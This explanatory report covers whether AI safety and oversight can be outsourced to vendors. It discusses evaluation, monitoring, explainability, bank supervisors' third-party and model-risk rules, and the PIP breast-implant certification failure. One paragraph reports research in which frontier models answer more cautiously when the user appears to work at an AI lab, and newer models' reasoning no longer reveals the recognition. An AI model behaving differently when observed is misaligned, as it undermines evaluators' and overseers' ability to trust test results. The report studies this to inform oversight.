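# Can AI Safety and Oversight Be Outsourced to Vendors?

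## What does it mean to outsource AI oversight?

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system behaves as its makers and users expect, and stepping in when it does not. A company can do this work with its own staff, but many now use vendors, which are outside organisations that supply a service or tool under a paid or unpaid agreement. Vendors test models before release, monitor them in daily use, and supply software that explains individual decisions. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate advanced AI.

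Demand for outsourced oversight extends well beyond AI developers. In a survey cited in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI tools in at least one business function. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies rarely have the technical information they need to test AI tools built by others. These companies depend on someone else's checks, but they are still accountable for what the tools do to their customers.

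Oversight of this kind has several functions, and companies buy them separately.

**Evaluation** is testing what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and what safeguards can stop it from doing. Accenture, for example, provides this service to Anthropic. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses), assessing their alignment with intended goals, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, which is different from its skill at a task.

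**Monitoring** means watching a system in operation for errors, misuse or unexpected behaviour. Amazon Web Services built SageMaker Model Monitor to do this. It compares the data reaching a live model with a baseline and sends an alert when the two diverge.

**Explainability** is the ability to say why a system gave a particular output. SageMaker Clarify, another Amazon product, estimates how much each input raised or lowered a given prediction.

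An evaluation covers one version of a system under test conditions, monitoring covers the system in use, and an explanation covers a single decision. A company can infer little about the others from good results in one.

### A lender and its four suppliers

A lender that decides on personal loans might buy a credit model from one firm, a test report on that model from a second, a monitoring service from a third and an explanation tool from a fourth. All four firms are vendors, and the first is also the model's developer. The lender is the deployer, the company that uses the model on real people. A financial regulator supervises the lender. The people affected are the loan applicants, who have no contract with any of the four vendors and probably do not know their names.

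| Purchase | What the lender receives | What the lender cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model | A score for each applicant | Training data, design choices, known weaknesses |
| Test report | Error rates and findings for one version | How hard the testers looked, and which tests they left out |
| Monitoring service | Alerts and a dashboard | Problems too small or too unusual to trigger an alert |
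| Explanation tool | Ranked reasons for each score | Whether those reasons match how the model produced the score |

Kalkar and colleagues divide the evidence needed for a thorough evaluation into upstream information, about how a developer built the model, and downstream information, about what happens when people use it. In the example, the developer holds the upstream information, and the lender holds the downstream information, if anyone collects it. The testing firm may see little of either, because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes this problem across the whole field. Only the lender has a contract with all four vendors, so only it is in a position to combine the information.

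It also has to notice when a finding no longer applies. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should hold only for a stated version, set of permitted uses, group of users and body of data. A test report on version 2 of the credit model does not cover version 3, and a report based on salaried applicants in one region does not cover self-employed applicants in another.

### Who ordered the test, and for whom?

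The lender's test report could come about in three quite different ways, and what it is worth to an outsider depends on which.

Suppose first that the lender has a duty to check the model before relying on it, and hires the testing firm to do so. This is an outsourced control, meaning a check that a company must run on itself but has a vendor carry out. It serves the lender, which needs to know whether the model is fit to use and to have a record that it checked.

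Now suppose that the credit model's developer hired the same testing firm and passes the report to potential customers. This is a commissioned evaluation, an assessment by an outsider whom the assessed company chose and gave access. It mainly serves the developer, which learns about its model's faults and gets a report to show buyers. Others benefit only as far as the developer lets them read it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors of unreleased models. The assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the contract treated their own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors, including the nonprofit evaluator METR, have published after such a review. A developer can also choose more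 generous terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) records that Anthropic gave METR's staff nearly the same access as an employee and said that METR would publish its risk assessments.

A mandated audit is an assessment that a law or regulator requires, under rules the assessed company does not set. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo annual third-party audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. California's SB 813, enacted the same year, lets the state designate independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems against set standards, but does not require developers to hire one. An assessment that a developer volunteers for under SB 813 is therefore commissioned rather than mandated.

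A mandated audit serves the regulator and, through the regulator, the public, but only for the risks the law names. An audit of whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon does not help an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused. Kalkar and colleagues make this criticism of American legislation in general. They argue that by organising evaluation around frontier companies, lawmakers confuse who should be evaluated with whose decisions the evidence should support.

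*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "verification" as confirming that a specific claim is true, and an "audit" as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, whether or not the law requires it. Companies describe work they commission as "independent" or "third-party". Both terms can be accurate, but they don't show who chose the assessor, who set the questions, or who can withhold the findings.

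### What a contract can move

Being accountable for a decision means having to answer for it, being able to change it, and being liable for its consequences. Contracts treat these three elements very differently.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask. The lender cannot transfer this duty to its vendors. An applicant who wants to know why her loan was refused will ask the lender, and so will the regulator. A contract can oblige the vendors to hand over records and make their engineers available, which helps, but the lender still has to answer. Bank supervisors base their outsourcing rules on the same principle. Anthropic also applies it to itself. It wrote of its Accenture partnership that embedded evaluators, assessors who work inside the company, "do not reduce our accountability", and that the safety of its models remains its responsibility.

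Remaining responsible for answering questions about an AI system is of little use if an organization can't answer them. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which used an algorithmic system and relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to fulfil requests for data. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in credible, complete and timely form, which impeded later audits. The agency was still responsible for answering, but it could no longer do so without its vendor.

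The power to change an AI system can easily pass to a vendor, often without anyone deciding that it should. If the lender buys its model, only the developer can retrain it. The lender still has cruder controls, such as raising the score an applicant needs, having staff review refusals, or switching the model off. But it may not be able to switch the model off in practice if it has dismissed the people who used to assess loans by hand. A careful contract can restore some of the lender's control, for example by requiring the developer to give advance notice of changes, correct faults by a deadline, and help the lender move to another supplier. Similarly, if the monitoring vendor sets the alert thresholds, it decides in practice which faults the lender hears about.

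Liability can be partly outsourced. Vendors can promise to cover the lender's losses from a failure, a promise known as an indemnity, but usually only up to a cap and only while the vendor is able to pay. The contract binds only the companies that signed it. It does not bind the applicant, and a regulator that finds the lender at fault need not consider how the lender and its vendors have agreed to divide the losses.

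The lender in the example can therefore end up fully answerable and bearing most of the liability, but with very little power. This can happen even though nothing in the four contracts is improper and each may look sensible on its own.

### Why the buyer struggles to judge the work

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the lender) pays an agent (the vendor) to act for it but cannot fully observe what the agent knows or does. The lender cannot tell before signing whether a testing firm is skilled or merely confident, or afterward whether the firm worked hard. Even an honest vendor may do less than the lender supposes, because thorough work costs more and the lender cannot distinguish it from less thorough work.

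In many trades, bad work eventually shows, as when a badly built roof leaks. Safety work is harder to judge because it succeeds when nothing goes wrong, and usually nothing goes wrong even if the work is poor. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in every 100 credit models have a serious defect, that a careful tester finds 80% of these defects and a careless one 20%, and that neither raises false alarms. Over 100 models, the careful tester will on average issue 96 clean reports and the careless tester 99, so a lender that buys a single report will almost certainly get a clean one from either. But about 4% of the careless tester's clean reports will have missed a defect, compared with about 1% of the careful tester's, and a lender that hired the careless tester will have no way to see that its risk is four times as high.

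When a client cannot see how hard a vendor works, the standard remedy is to pay by results, but this suits AI oversight badly. A bonus for a clean report would reward assessors for overlooking defects, and a bonus for each defect would encourage them to report trivial ones. OpenAI says it never bases payment on an assessment's results. That policy removes one bad incentive, but it does not show the client how hard the assessor worked.

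Other trades get around this problem with shared standards, so a buyer can at least ask whether the work met them. AI evaluation has few such standards. No standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and without common technical standards buyers struggle to compare results from different assessors. A test may also measure the wrong thing. For example, a test meant to show whether a model could help make a biological weapon may instead measure general knowledge of microbiology. Readers often need to know how a test was built to spot this, which is why Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe the line between developing, running and interpreting evaluations as blurry. A lender that buys only the finished report may be unable to interpret it.

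Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust models and users change their habits.

Some AI systems behave differently when they are being examined, which complicates oversight. Krywko describes research from August 2026 in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. This problem might affect a lender that uses a language model to read applications, but it is unlikely to arise with a conventional credit model that turns a form into a number.

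### The case for buying

The plainest reason many companies buy oversight despite the disadvantages is that they cannot hire the people to do it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, notes that few experts combine deep knowledge of AI with knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, and that using outside assessors means a developer doesn't have to keep a large permanent team for every possible risk. A lender is unlikely to find this expertise easier to hire than the leading AI companies do. Vendors face the shortage too, and few can offer a team whose expertise matches the development team's role for role. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs this match.

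Outsiders also bring methods the developer did not think of, and there is some evidence that this works. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers then fixed them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it deliberately trained the model towards dangerous uses to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks examining that work, and OpenAI changed its final method in response to their recommendations.

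Scale is another reason to involve outsiders. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) estimated that general-purpose AI systems had reached about a billion people in dozens of languages, and doubted that any internal team had fluent speakers of them all. He wanted in-house and outside testing to complement each other. Vendors that work for many clients can also recognise faults they have seen elsewhere. One credible assessment can spare hundreds of buyers from repeating it, which matters to the lender because a thousand other lenders may be using the same credit model.

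The last argument for outside oversight is that social and commercial pressures can weaken internal checks. Close-knit teams tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, a pattern psychologists call groupthink. Brundage and colleagues also describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outside evaluators don't have that deadline, but they may worry about losing a client. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Outsiders may also share the assumptions of the people they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, and cite other researchers who fear an ideological "monoculture".

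These are good reasons to add outside assessors, but not to replace internal safety teams with them. The Frontier Model Forum holds that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems far better than outsiders can. The Forum speaks for companies that would rather keep control of their own safety decisions, so its view deserves some caution. But Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than developers now accept, say the same about auditing. The gpt-oss review supports their view. OpenAI asked its assessors to examine the experiments rather than repeat them, since few organisations outside the major AI labs had the infrastructure to run them.

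An outsider can complement the work of a frontier developer's internal teams, but a lender that has bought its model, test report, monitoring and explanations may have no internal process left to complement, unless it keeps people who can question the report, set the alert thresholds and turn the model off.

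## What do bank supervisors require when a bank outsources a control?

Banks have bought services from outside firms for decades, so their supervisors have had longer than most regulators to decide who is responsible when a vendor fails. Their central rule is that a bank may hand a task to a vendor, but its board of directors stays responsible for it. Most of the detailed outsourcing requirements are meant to keep that responsibility from existing only in name, as it did at Michigan's unemployment agency. If the lender in the earlier example is a bank, these rules apply to it directly.

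In February 2005 the Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, published nine principles in *Outsourcing in financial services*. The principles make a firm's board responsible for its outsourcing policy and the activities carried on under it. They also call for firms to make sure that outsourcing does not reduce their ability to meet obligations to customers and regulators, or hinder supervision.

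The Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) replaced that paper for banks. The Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, wrote nine principles for banks and three for supervisors. The first gives the board "ultimate responsibility for the oversight of the bank's third-party risks". The board keeps this responsibility even when the bank and a vendor have agreed to share responsibility for a service.

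The larger change was in scope. The 2005 definition of outsourcing covered only continuing work that a firm would normally do itself. The Committee now covers any formal arrangement under which a vendor performs a service for a bank, because banks had come to depend on vendors for things they had never done themselves. For example, the lender probably never had a department that watched AI models for unexpected behaviour, so under the 2005 definition its managers could have argued that hiring a vendor to do this was not outsourcing.

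The Committee cannot compel banks to follow its standards, so national authorities have to put them into effect. It wrote the principles for large, internationally active banks and expects each bank to apply them in proportion to its size and risks.

### The life cycle of a monitoring service

The Committee's guidance covers every stage of a vendor relationship, from initial planning to the end of the contract, and the lender's monitoring service has to go through all of them.

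The bank assesses the risks before it picks a vendor. It works out what could go wrong, how long it could tolerate an interruption, what data the vendor would hold and how easily another firm could take over. It also decides whether the service is critical, meaning that its failure could significantly impair the bank's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal and regulatory obligations. The Committee expects much more of critical arrangements. A lender should treat monitoring as critical if it is the only means of noticing that the lender's model has begun to refuse people unlawfully. Loans would still go out if the monitoring stopped, but its failure would threaten a legal obligation.

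Due diligence then looks at a particular vendor. The Committee's list covers technical ability, staffing, financial soundness, past complaints and litigation, control over subcontractors, and conflicts of interest. A monitoring vendor would have such a conflict if it belonged to the same corporate group as the developer of the credit model, because every serious alert would reflect badly on a sister company. The bank should also compare the risks of buying the service with the risks of going without it, and find out what leaving the vendor would cost. Due diligence works only if someone at the bank can judge the answers, though the Committee allows outside experts to supplement the bank's own staff.

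The contract determines what rights the bank will have when it needs them later. The Committee asks banks to consider a long list of terms for any vendor contract and to include them in critical contracts. These include the bank's right to enter the vendor's premises, audit the vendor and obtain information, and similar rights for the bank's supervisors as far as the law permits. The contract should also specify who owns the data and models, and any limits on the vendor's liability.

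A lender can exercise its audit rights without sending its own auditors. Several banks can pool the work, or the vendor can commission an audit and share the report with its customers, who should review it critically. Certificates, such as those for International Organization for Standardization standards, give a comparable baseline. For a critical service, though, the Committee tells banks to use several forms of assurance. A lender that relies only on its monitoring vendor's certificate would fall short of this.

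The contract needs separate terms for subcontractors. Suppose the monitoring vendor sends loan officers' notes to a language model run by another company. The Committee calls that company an "nth party", and a key one if the bank cannot receive a critical service without it. If it is key, the bank should have notice before the vendor changes that subcontractor, reports of incidents there, and rights to audit it and obtain information from it. The vendor should also pass its own obligations down the chain of subcontractors. A small monitoring firm probably could not get a large AI company to accept such terms.

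The Committee wants contracts for critical services to set out the minimum information that a vendor must report about an incident. If a contract defines an incident only as an outage or a data breach, the vendor would not have to report the failure the lender should fear most, in which a software update switches off one type of alert while the service appears to run normally. The lender has to include such failures in the definition.

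After signing the contract, the bank has to oversee the monitoring service. It should track performance against agreed measures, keep a register of its vendors and their key subcontractors, report to senior management and the board, and reassess the arrangement whenever something important changes, including when the vendor adopts new technology. Uptime and response time are the easiest measures to write into a contract, but a service can meet both targets and still miss serious faults. The bank would learn more by counting the faults that its own staff found, or its customers complained about, before the service detected them.

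The last stage is exit, for which the Committee distinguishes a plan for an orderly departure from a strategy for a sudden one, such as when the vendor collapses. Banks should test their exit plans for budget, staff, infrastructure, transfer of knowledge and access to data. The lender would need to take its alert history, its thresholds and above all the baseline, since without it a new vendor could not tell how far current applicants differ from those for whom the lender approved the model. If no alternative vendor exists, the lender needs another way to carry on, such as having staff review a sample of decisions each week or restricting the model to small loans until monitoring resumes.

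The three remaining principles are for supervisors, who should examine how each bank manages its vendors, look for vendors that many banks depend on, and cooperate across sectors and borders.

### Rules in Europe, guidance in America

The same expectations have very different legal force depending on where the lender operates.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
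| Main text | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Prudential Regulation Authority's outsourcing rules and its supervisory statement SS2/21 | Interagency guidance of June 2023 |
| Legal force | Binding regulation | Binding rules, plus a statement of how the regulator expects banks to meet them | Non-binding guidance |
| Scope | Information and communication technology services | Outsourcing, and other vendor arrangements in proportion to risk | All third-party relationships |
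| Audit and access rights | Compulsory in contracts for critical or important functions | Expected for material outsourcing | Recommended, according to risk |
| Position in December 2026 | Applicable since January 2025 | In effect since March 2022 | Current, with a replacement out for comment |

DORA gives banks the least flexibility. A bank that uses a technology vendor remains fully responsible at all times for complying with the regulation and with financial services law, and its management body bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts for the authorities. It must also report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, so a vendor that is slow to notify the bank can put it in breach. DORA defines technology services as digital and data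 services that a vendor supplies on an ongoing basis. Monitoring software clearly fits that definition, but a single test report from a team of human assessors probably does not, even though the bank may rely on it just as heavily.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime also makes named executives personally accountable for defined areas of a bank's business, including outsourcing. British regulators fined TSB Bank for a failed computer migration that relied on a supplier, and later fined the bank's former chief information officer.

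US regulators are revising their guidance on how banks manage vendors. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the current joint guidance in June 2023 over the objection of one Federal Reserve governor, according to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed to replace it. The agencies called the 2023 text "overly detailed" and wanted to leave behind "process-driven approaches", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Under the proposal, banks would still be liable for what vendors do when performing regulated banking activities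 for them. The agencies have extended the comment deadline to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and will withdraw the 2023 guidance only once they have finished the new one.

The three banking agencies also sit on the Basel Committee, which had published its step-by-step principles only nine months earlier. An international bank may soon face some supervisors who expect documented steps and others who see an emphasis on steps as part of the problem.

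Since 2022, US rules have directly required firms that provide certain services to banks to tell those banks as soon as possible about any computer security incident that materially disrupts the services for four hours or more. This requirement would not apply if a monitoring service stopped detecting faults without anyone realizing.

### Validating a model that someone else built

The lender also has to check the credit model itself, which bankers call validation. American supervisors have addressed validation separately since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted that guidance in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, whose text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

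Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits this definition. The monitoring service may fit it too, if it uses statistical methods to estimate how far applicants have drifted from the baseline. A simple rule that sends an alert when refusals pass 40% does not fit the definition.

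Validation has three parts. The first, a review of conceptual soundness, covers whether the design makes sense, including the data the developers chose, what they assumed and how they tested the result. The second, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. The third, ongoing monitoring, checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. All three involve "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get something changed.

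Outcomes analysis is the part that a buyer can do without seeing inside the model. Suppose the credit model gives each of 2,000 approved borrowers a 4% chance of default. The lender should expect about 80 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 9, so chance alone would rarely produce more than 98. If 140 borrowers default, the lender can tell from its own records that the model is wrong about this group or conditions have changed. But it will have waited a year or more to find out. It also learns nothing about the people the model refused, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid.

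For a model built in-house, a review of conceptual soundness would fill some of that gap, but vendors often withhold the information such a review requires. The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they hold that the same principles apply. The bank should understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and record and justify any changes made to suit its own business. It may have outsiders validate the model. Where the model's theory cannot be checked directly, SR 26-2 allows other methods, such as interpretability measures or comparison with other models.

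The older guidance, SR 11-7, advised banks to keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model in-house as possible, in case the vendor went out of business or either side ended the contract. This advice matters a great deal to the lender, but the vendor section of SR 26-2 omits it. SR 11-7 also said that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in the result. In SR 26-2, the agencies still ask for sufficient independence, but they judge a validation by its rigour and effectiveness rather than by where the reviewers sit in the organisation. There is a fair case for this, since an independent department can still validate models badly, but rigour is harder for an examiner to check than the reviewers' place in the organisation.

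### How far SR 26-2 reaches

Three limits decide whether any of this affects a particular lender.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers a smaller bank only if the bank is heavily exposed to model risk, either because it has many complex models or because its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The agencies reason that small banks already have controls suited to their size. But most American banks are below the $30 billion threshold, and small banks are the least likely to have anyone who can question a vendor's model.

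The guidance is also non-binding, and the agencies state explicitly that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. In a footnote, they reserve the possibility of acting if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner therefore has to show harm or illegality, or the prospect of either, whereas a missing validation report might once have been enough to raise a concern.

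Finally, the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, from SR 26-2, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. If a language model summarises an applicant's bank statements and the lender's conventional credit model uses the summary as an input, the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model. The agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management for the AI that the guidance excludes.

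The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the 1997 examiners' guidance on credit scoring models. The OCC said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

Nearly eight months later, that request does not seem to have appeared. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, includes the September proposal on vendors but no request about AI or models. The list skips two numbers, so it doesn't quite prove that no request was issued.

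On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the term it now uses, following an executive order, for what the law calls artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. One of its sixteen components covers vendors. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

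Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the OCC's framework creates no requirements or expectations for banks. According to the firm, banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks when they rely on a vendor's model or one that changes continuously. This flexibility is sensible, but it sets no minimum for those checks. A bank could use it to justify testing a vendor's model more often because the model keeps changing, or less thoroughly because it belongs to someone else.

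### What an examiner can do

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's federal supervisor regulate and examine outsourced bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. AI monitoring closely resembles statistical work, so the supervisor could plausibly examine a vendor that does it for a bank. The bank would still have to carry out its own checks. European and British authorities have gone further with the largest vendors, which they can oversee directly as critical third parties.

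The US agencies have recently turned their attention to core providers, the companies that run the central account and transaction systems of smaller banks. The OCC first asked for evidence on community banks' difficulties with these companies in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement with Core Service Providers*. In September 2026 the agencies announced closer supervision of some core providers' services. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reported the agencies' complaint that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. If small banks cannot get clear answers about core banking, an old and well-understood technology, they are unlikely to do better with AI companies.

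Examiners have far stronger powers over the bank itself. At the largest American banks, resident examiners work on site all year. Federal law lets an examiner of a national bank investigate all of its affairs thoroughly and question its officers and agents under oath. The bank does not choose its examiner, and it pays for supervision through fees that the OCC sets. A senior examiner who leaves the agency must wait a year before working for a bank that he or she recently examined. Examiners can record a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank is expected to correct, and their agency can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Examiners' reports are confidential, so the public rarely learns what they found. Anthropic has likened METR's staff inside the company to resident examiners, although METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement and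 an examiner's depends on law.

In August 2026 two of the agencies narrowed how examiners may use these powers. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026) describes a rule, issued with the FDIC, that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and directs examiners' attention to material financial risks and compliance with banking laws. The accounting firm PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) calls the result a "higher bar" for both enforcement actions and matters requiring attention. Together with SR 26-2, the rule could leave a gap in the supervision of outsourced AI controls. A poorly chosen monitoring service causes the lender little financial loss until it misses something, so an examiner who spots the weakness early may find it hard to call it a material financial risk.

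The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to scrap the new limits. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her argument that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI risks. The agencies say examiners had been taking up too much of banks' attention with matters of process. That complaint has some merit here, because a bank can collect extensive paperwork on a vendor without learning whether the vendor's product works.

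Examiners are nonetheless asking more about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they had begun to raise it in routine examinations by June. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed people who described stepped-up efforts to contain AI risks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. This playbook may matter more to a small lender than SR 26-2.

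### Where AI oversight outgrows the rules

Much of this applies readily to AI. The lender can name a responsible executive, decide whether its monitoring is critical, demand notice of new model versions and rehearse an exit. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues more generally in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance has stopped short of rules.

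The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes SR 26-2 for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems of AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. It cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover. The growth must have started from very few cases, since hardly anyone used generative AI commercially in 2021. The gaps in cover are more worrying for a bank, because a vendor's promise to pay for losses is worth little if the vendor's insurer won't cover them.

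Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must face its risks anyway. This is legally correct, since the board's responsibility never depended on detailed guidance. However, Stanley does not say what a board would have to do to meet that responsibility.

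Harker's case is convincing for governance but weaker for the model itself, because the rules on vendors were developed around services that a customer could inspect. An auditor who visits a data centre can check who holds the administrators' passwords and whether the backups restore. With full access to an AI developer, the same auditor might still not learn how a language model will treat a self-employed applicant with an irregular income, because even the developer's engineers cannot read the answer off the model's billions of numerical parameters. In practice, the lender would rarely get full access. The right to audit, on which much of the contract stage depends, therefore gives the lender evidence about the vendor's organisation but very little about how the model will behave.

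The lender can still test the system from outside. It can submit invented applications, change one detail at a time and compare the answers, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor announces a new version. These tests provide real evidence, which may be enough for a conventional credit model. But a language model has far too many possible inputs to cover, and many of its outputs, such as a summary of an applicant's circumstances, can't be checked against later events the way a credit score can be checked against defaults.

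Some in the industry want banks to share the work of vetting vendors rather than have every bank question every vendor. In May 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) proposed that regulators support common standards and certification for vendors, and raised the Bank Service Company Act as a longer-term tool for holding vendors to account. Independent Banker's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) notes that the discussion behind the report included generative AI and cloud companies as well as banks. Vendors also benefit from certification, since one certificate could spare them hundreds of questionnaires. Using the Act still deserves attention because a federal examiner can demand answers from an AI vendor that a small bank cannot, and can do it once for all the vendor's client banks.

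The bank rules fit AI developers less well than lenders. The rules protect a bank from a vendor that knows more than the bank does, but an AI developer knows more than the evaluator it hires and controls what the evaluator sees. Due diligence on the evaluator's finances and staffing would not change that. A bank that chose an accommodating vendor would still face an examiner it had not chosen, whereas American AI developers have no federal supervisor with a comparable right to enter their offices and question their staff under oath.

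## When have outsourced checks hidden problems?

Bank supervisors' rules account for the risk that a purchased check will fail without the buyer noticing. This has happened in other industries, sometimes with many deaths. Four cases are known well enough to compare: breast implants in France, a mining dam in Brazil, a clothing factory in Pakistan, and security audits of American software companies. In each, the company being checked chose and paid the firm that checked it. The law required the checks in the first two cases, but that alone did not prevent the problem. The allegations in the fourth case remain unproven.

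### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. European law allowed it to sell them only after a "notified body", a private certifier approved by a government, had examined its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and testing its products. The manufacturer appoints the notified body and pays its fees. PIP appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose task was to audit the quality system (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017).

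TÜV reviewed PIP's design documents and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not test finished implants or read the company's purchase records. PIP had told TÜV that it used an approved medical gel, but filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Before TÜV's visits, employees hid the drums of industrial silicone and prepared records that mentioned only the approved gel.

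An auditor could have found the fraud through simple arithmetic on the purchase records, without opening a single implant. In an invented example, a manufacturer that sells 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel, needs at least 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 5 tonnes of approved gel, something else is in the implants.

According to DW, the scandal surfaced in 2010 after doctors noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing abnormally often. French government inspectors went to the factory that March and found the industrial silicone. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. With the company bankrupt and its founder convicted of fraud, many of the women sought compensation from TÜV.

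Courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had done anything wrong. A German appeal court rejected a claim by Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008. According to Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*, the court reasoned that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough if nothing had aroused suspicion. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, later held in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies do exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions for liability to national law. It found no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. A notified body had to do more only when it had evidence that a device might not comply. This is a weak safeguard against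 fraud, because a certifier that visits by appointment and reads what the manufacturer hands over is unlikely to find such evidence.

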